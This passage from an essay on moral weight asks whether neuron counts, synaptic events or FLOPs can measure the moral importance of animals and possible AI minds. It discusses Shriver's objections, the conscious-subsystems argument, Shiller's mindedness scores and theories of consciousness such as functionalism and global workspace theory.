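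A crude measure can also be good enough when the difference between two options is large. A cow provides as many calories as 135 chickens, so a person who eats beef instead of chicken causes far fewer deaths. Alexander estimates that cows have six times as many cortical neurons as chickens. Even if a cow counted as much as 20 chickens, eating beef would still do less harm by this measure.

One argument that more neurons should mean more moral weight is that animals with more neurons tend to be more intelligent, and intelligence matters morally. Rethink Priorities doubts both claims. Bees have few neurons, but they can recognise by touch an object they have only seen, or by sight one they have only touched, and they appear to play. Few people think a child's pain matters less than an adult's because the child would do worse on an intelligence test. Intelligence may even reduce suffering, since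 a person can take comfort in knowing that a pain will soon end.

Another argument is that more neurons produce more intense experiences, but Shriver concludes that the pattern of activity matters more than the number of neurons involved. Some studies have found that people who are more sensitive to pain have a thicker cortex in certain areas, but chronic pain often goes with a smaller volume in areas related to pain. In 2013, Wager and colleagues used brain scans to tell with over 90% accuracy whether someone was in physical pain. Their method depended on lower activity in some places as well as higher activity in others.

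Shriver also imagines replacing a direct connection in a small network with a chain of five neurons that only pass the signal along. The network now has 62.5% more neurons but responds to every input exactly as before, so it seems odd to say that its moral weight has risen by 62.5%.

A defender of neuron counts can answer that real brains contain few such useless neurons, because neurons take resources to maintain and brains tend to remove useless ones. Shriver accepts that this partly supports the proposal. A brain also needs some minimum number of neurons for any ability that matters morally, such as locating a pain in the body. But where researchers can test for the ability itself, the neuron count adds little information. Rethink Priorities therefore recommends using neuron counts as one measure among several.

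The boldest argument for a large human advantage relies on low probabilities. Fischer, Shriver and St. Jules, in *Do Brains Contain Many Conscious Subsystems?*, consider the possibility that groups of neurons inside a brain have experiences of their own that the person cannot report. Suppose a human brain contains 390 groups the size of a chicken's brain. If there is a 20% chance that such a group would be conscious by itself, and a 20% chance that it would stay conscious as part of a larger brain, the expected number of conscious subjects in a human is

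1 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 390 ≈ 17

A chicken would have one. With much smaller groups, the numbers become enormous, even at low probabilities.

Fischer and colleagues reply that chickens would have small conscious groups of neurons too. Any theory that makes such groups likely to be conscious also makes consciousness more likely in mites and ants, and there are about 20 quadrillion ants. They also doubt that many groups of neurons meet the requirements for consciousness, however complicated their activity is.

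### Do the objections apply to synaptic events and FLOPs?

Shriver does not cover AI in the report but notes that neuron counts could in principle apply to it if they stand for information-processing capacity. Synaptic events and FLOPs are more direct attempts to measure that capacity, so they avoid some of the objections to neuron counts. A count of synaptic events reflects how many connections each neuron has and how often it fires, which a neuron count ignores. This omission makes neuron counts misleading for elephants, for example.

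Rethink Priorities points out that people can count neurons fairly well but cannot yet measure a brain's full processing capacity. By contrast, developers can record exactly how many FLOPs an AI system uses. This makes FLOPs a convenient measure of moral weight, but not necessarily a good one.

The objection about patterns still applies. Shriver rejects the idea that each spike adds a certain amount of "mental stuff". One neuron may fire after a single incoming spike, while another needs many, and inhibitory spikes make firing less likely. The same number of synaptic events can therefore have very different effects, including on how an animal feels.

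The example of the five extra neurons is an even bigger problem for FLOPs. Each added neuron also adds synaptic events, but a program can waste far more operations than a brain is likely to. A programmer could make a chip do every multiplication twice and discard the second answer, which would double the FLOPs without changing what the system does. Similarly, a language model that works almost as well after pruning 60% of its weights could run on about 40% as many of these operations, but it is hard to see why its interests, if it had any, should count only 40% as much.

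If minds were weighted by FLOP/s, the total weight in Shiller's estimates would also be the same however the computing power was divided. The 44 million minds based on Llama-2 7B would each count for about 1/700 of a human brain, so together they would have the same weight as 62,000 brain-sized minds. If every mind counted equally, the 44 million smaller minds would together have about 700 times the weight of the 62,000 brain-sized ones.

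The doubts about intelligence apply here too, since faster or more capable thinking need not mean stronger feelings. The argument from minimum requirements also applies. If an ability that matters morally requires some minimum amount of computation, a program below that minimum cannot have it. An operation count could rule out such programs if anyone knew the minimum, but a program above it might still lack the ability.

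Shiller tries weighting systems by their traits and active hours instead of by FLOPs. A system scores from 1 to 3 on each of the five traits, and the square of its total, divided by 225, gives a "mindedness" between 0 and 1. A system with a total of 10 counts about twice as much as one with a total of 7. Shiller then multiplies mindedness by the hours the system is active. Virtual friends and simulated people in virtual worlds both score 0.87, but a simulated person who is active all week counts 28 times as much as a virtual friend who is active for six hours. The squaring is somewhat arbitrary, but the scores at least depend on a system's traits.

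### Does organisation matter, or only behaviour?

Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s cannot be used to determine whether a system has experiences. He defines a task as producing the right outputs from given inputs, and excludes consciousness and moral status if they consist of anything more than that. A machine that does everything a brain can do may or may not be conscious or have moral status. Using his figure to count conscious minds therefore requires a further assumption.

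One possible assumption is that behaviour alone determines whether a system has a mind. A giant table that listed a suitable reply to every possible conversation could talk like a person while doing almost no arithmetic. On this assumption, it would have as good a claim to a mind as a detailed simulation of a brain. Wiring would matter only because it affects behaviour, and two systems that behaved alike would count equally, however many FLOPs they used.

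Functionalism, a leading philosophical theory of mind, holds that what makes something a pain or a belief is how it relates to the senses, to other mental states and to behaviour. For example, a pain might cause a worry, which in turn changes a plan. Looking up a reply in a table involves nothing like this. Two networks could do the same number of operations and give the same answers even if only one had the internal organisation that functionalism requires.

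Global workspace theory is more specific about this organisation. It holds that a mental state is conscious when its content is broadcast to many other parts of the system. A network whose parts all receive the same central signal might meet this condition, but a network with as many connections and no such signal would not. The wiring objection is strongest here because an operation count leaves out whether content is broadcast, which is what matters under this theory.

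The philosopher Ned Block used a thought experiment to argue against functionalism. Fischer and colleagues quote a version in which tiny men inside a hollow head do the work of a brain. Each man watches for one combination of a posted card and a light, then presses a button and changes the card. Together, they make the body behave as a particular person would. In a second version, a billion people with radios do the same job. Block thought it absurd that either system could have that person's mental states, but some philosophers accept that it could.

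In Block's version with the tiny men, each step can take a single button press, whereas a brain has 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synaptic events per second. If functionalism is true and Block's scheme captures how a mind is organised, two systems could have the same experiences while performing hugely different numbers of operations.

According to identity theories, consciousness is instead a physical property, usually of nervous systems. If chips lack that property, no number of FLOP/s will make them conscious, even if they simulate every synapse. It may also matter whether a theory is about the connections in the simulated brain or those in the chip, since the chip's circuits stay the same whatever network it runs.

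None of these theories is easy to test on AI. Fischer and colleagues point out that much of the evidence for theories such as global workspace comes from predicting when people will report an experience. A theory might predict these reports well without explaining why anything is conscious, so its success with people does not show that it would be right about a computer.

Someone who thinks organisation matters could copy a human brain in detail to be safe, but this may take far more computation than performing the same tasks. Carlsmith cites an informal poll at a brain emulation workshop, where the consensus was that a faithful copy would need a level of detail somewhere between individual spikes and the chemistry inside cells. The estimates for those two levels are 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ FLOP/s. They are very rough, and the workshop's attendees may not be typical of neuroscientists. At 10¹⁸ FLOP/s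 per brain, the computing power that Shiller's calculation allots to 62,000 minds in 2030 would run only 62. At 10²⁵, all the world's AI chips in 2030 could not run one.
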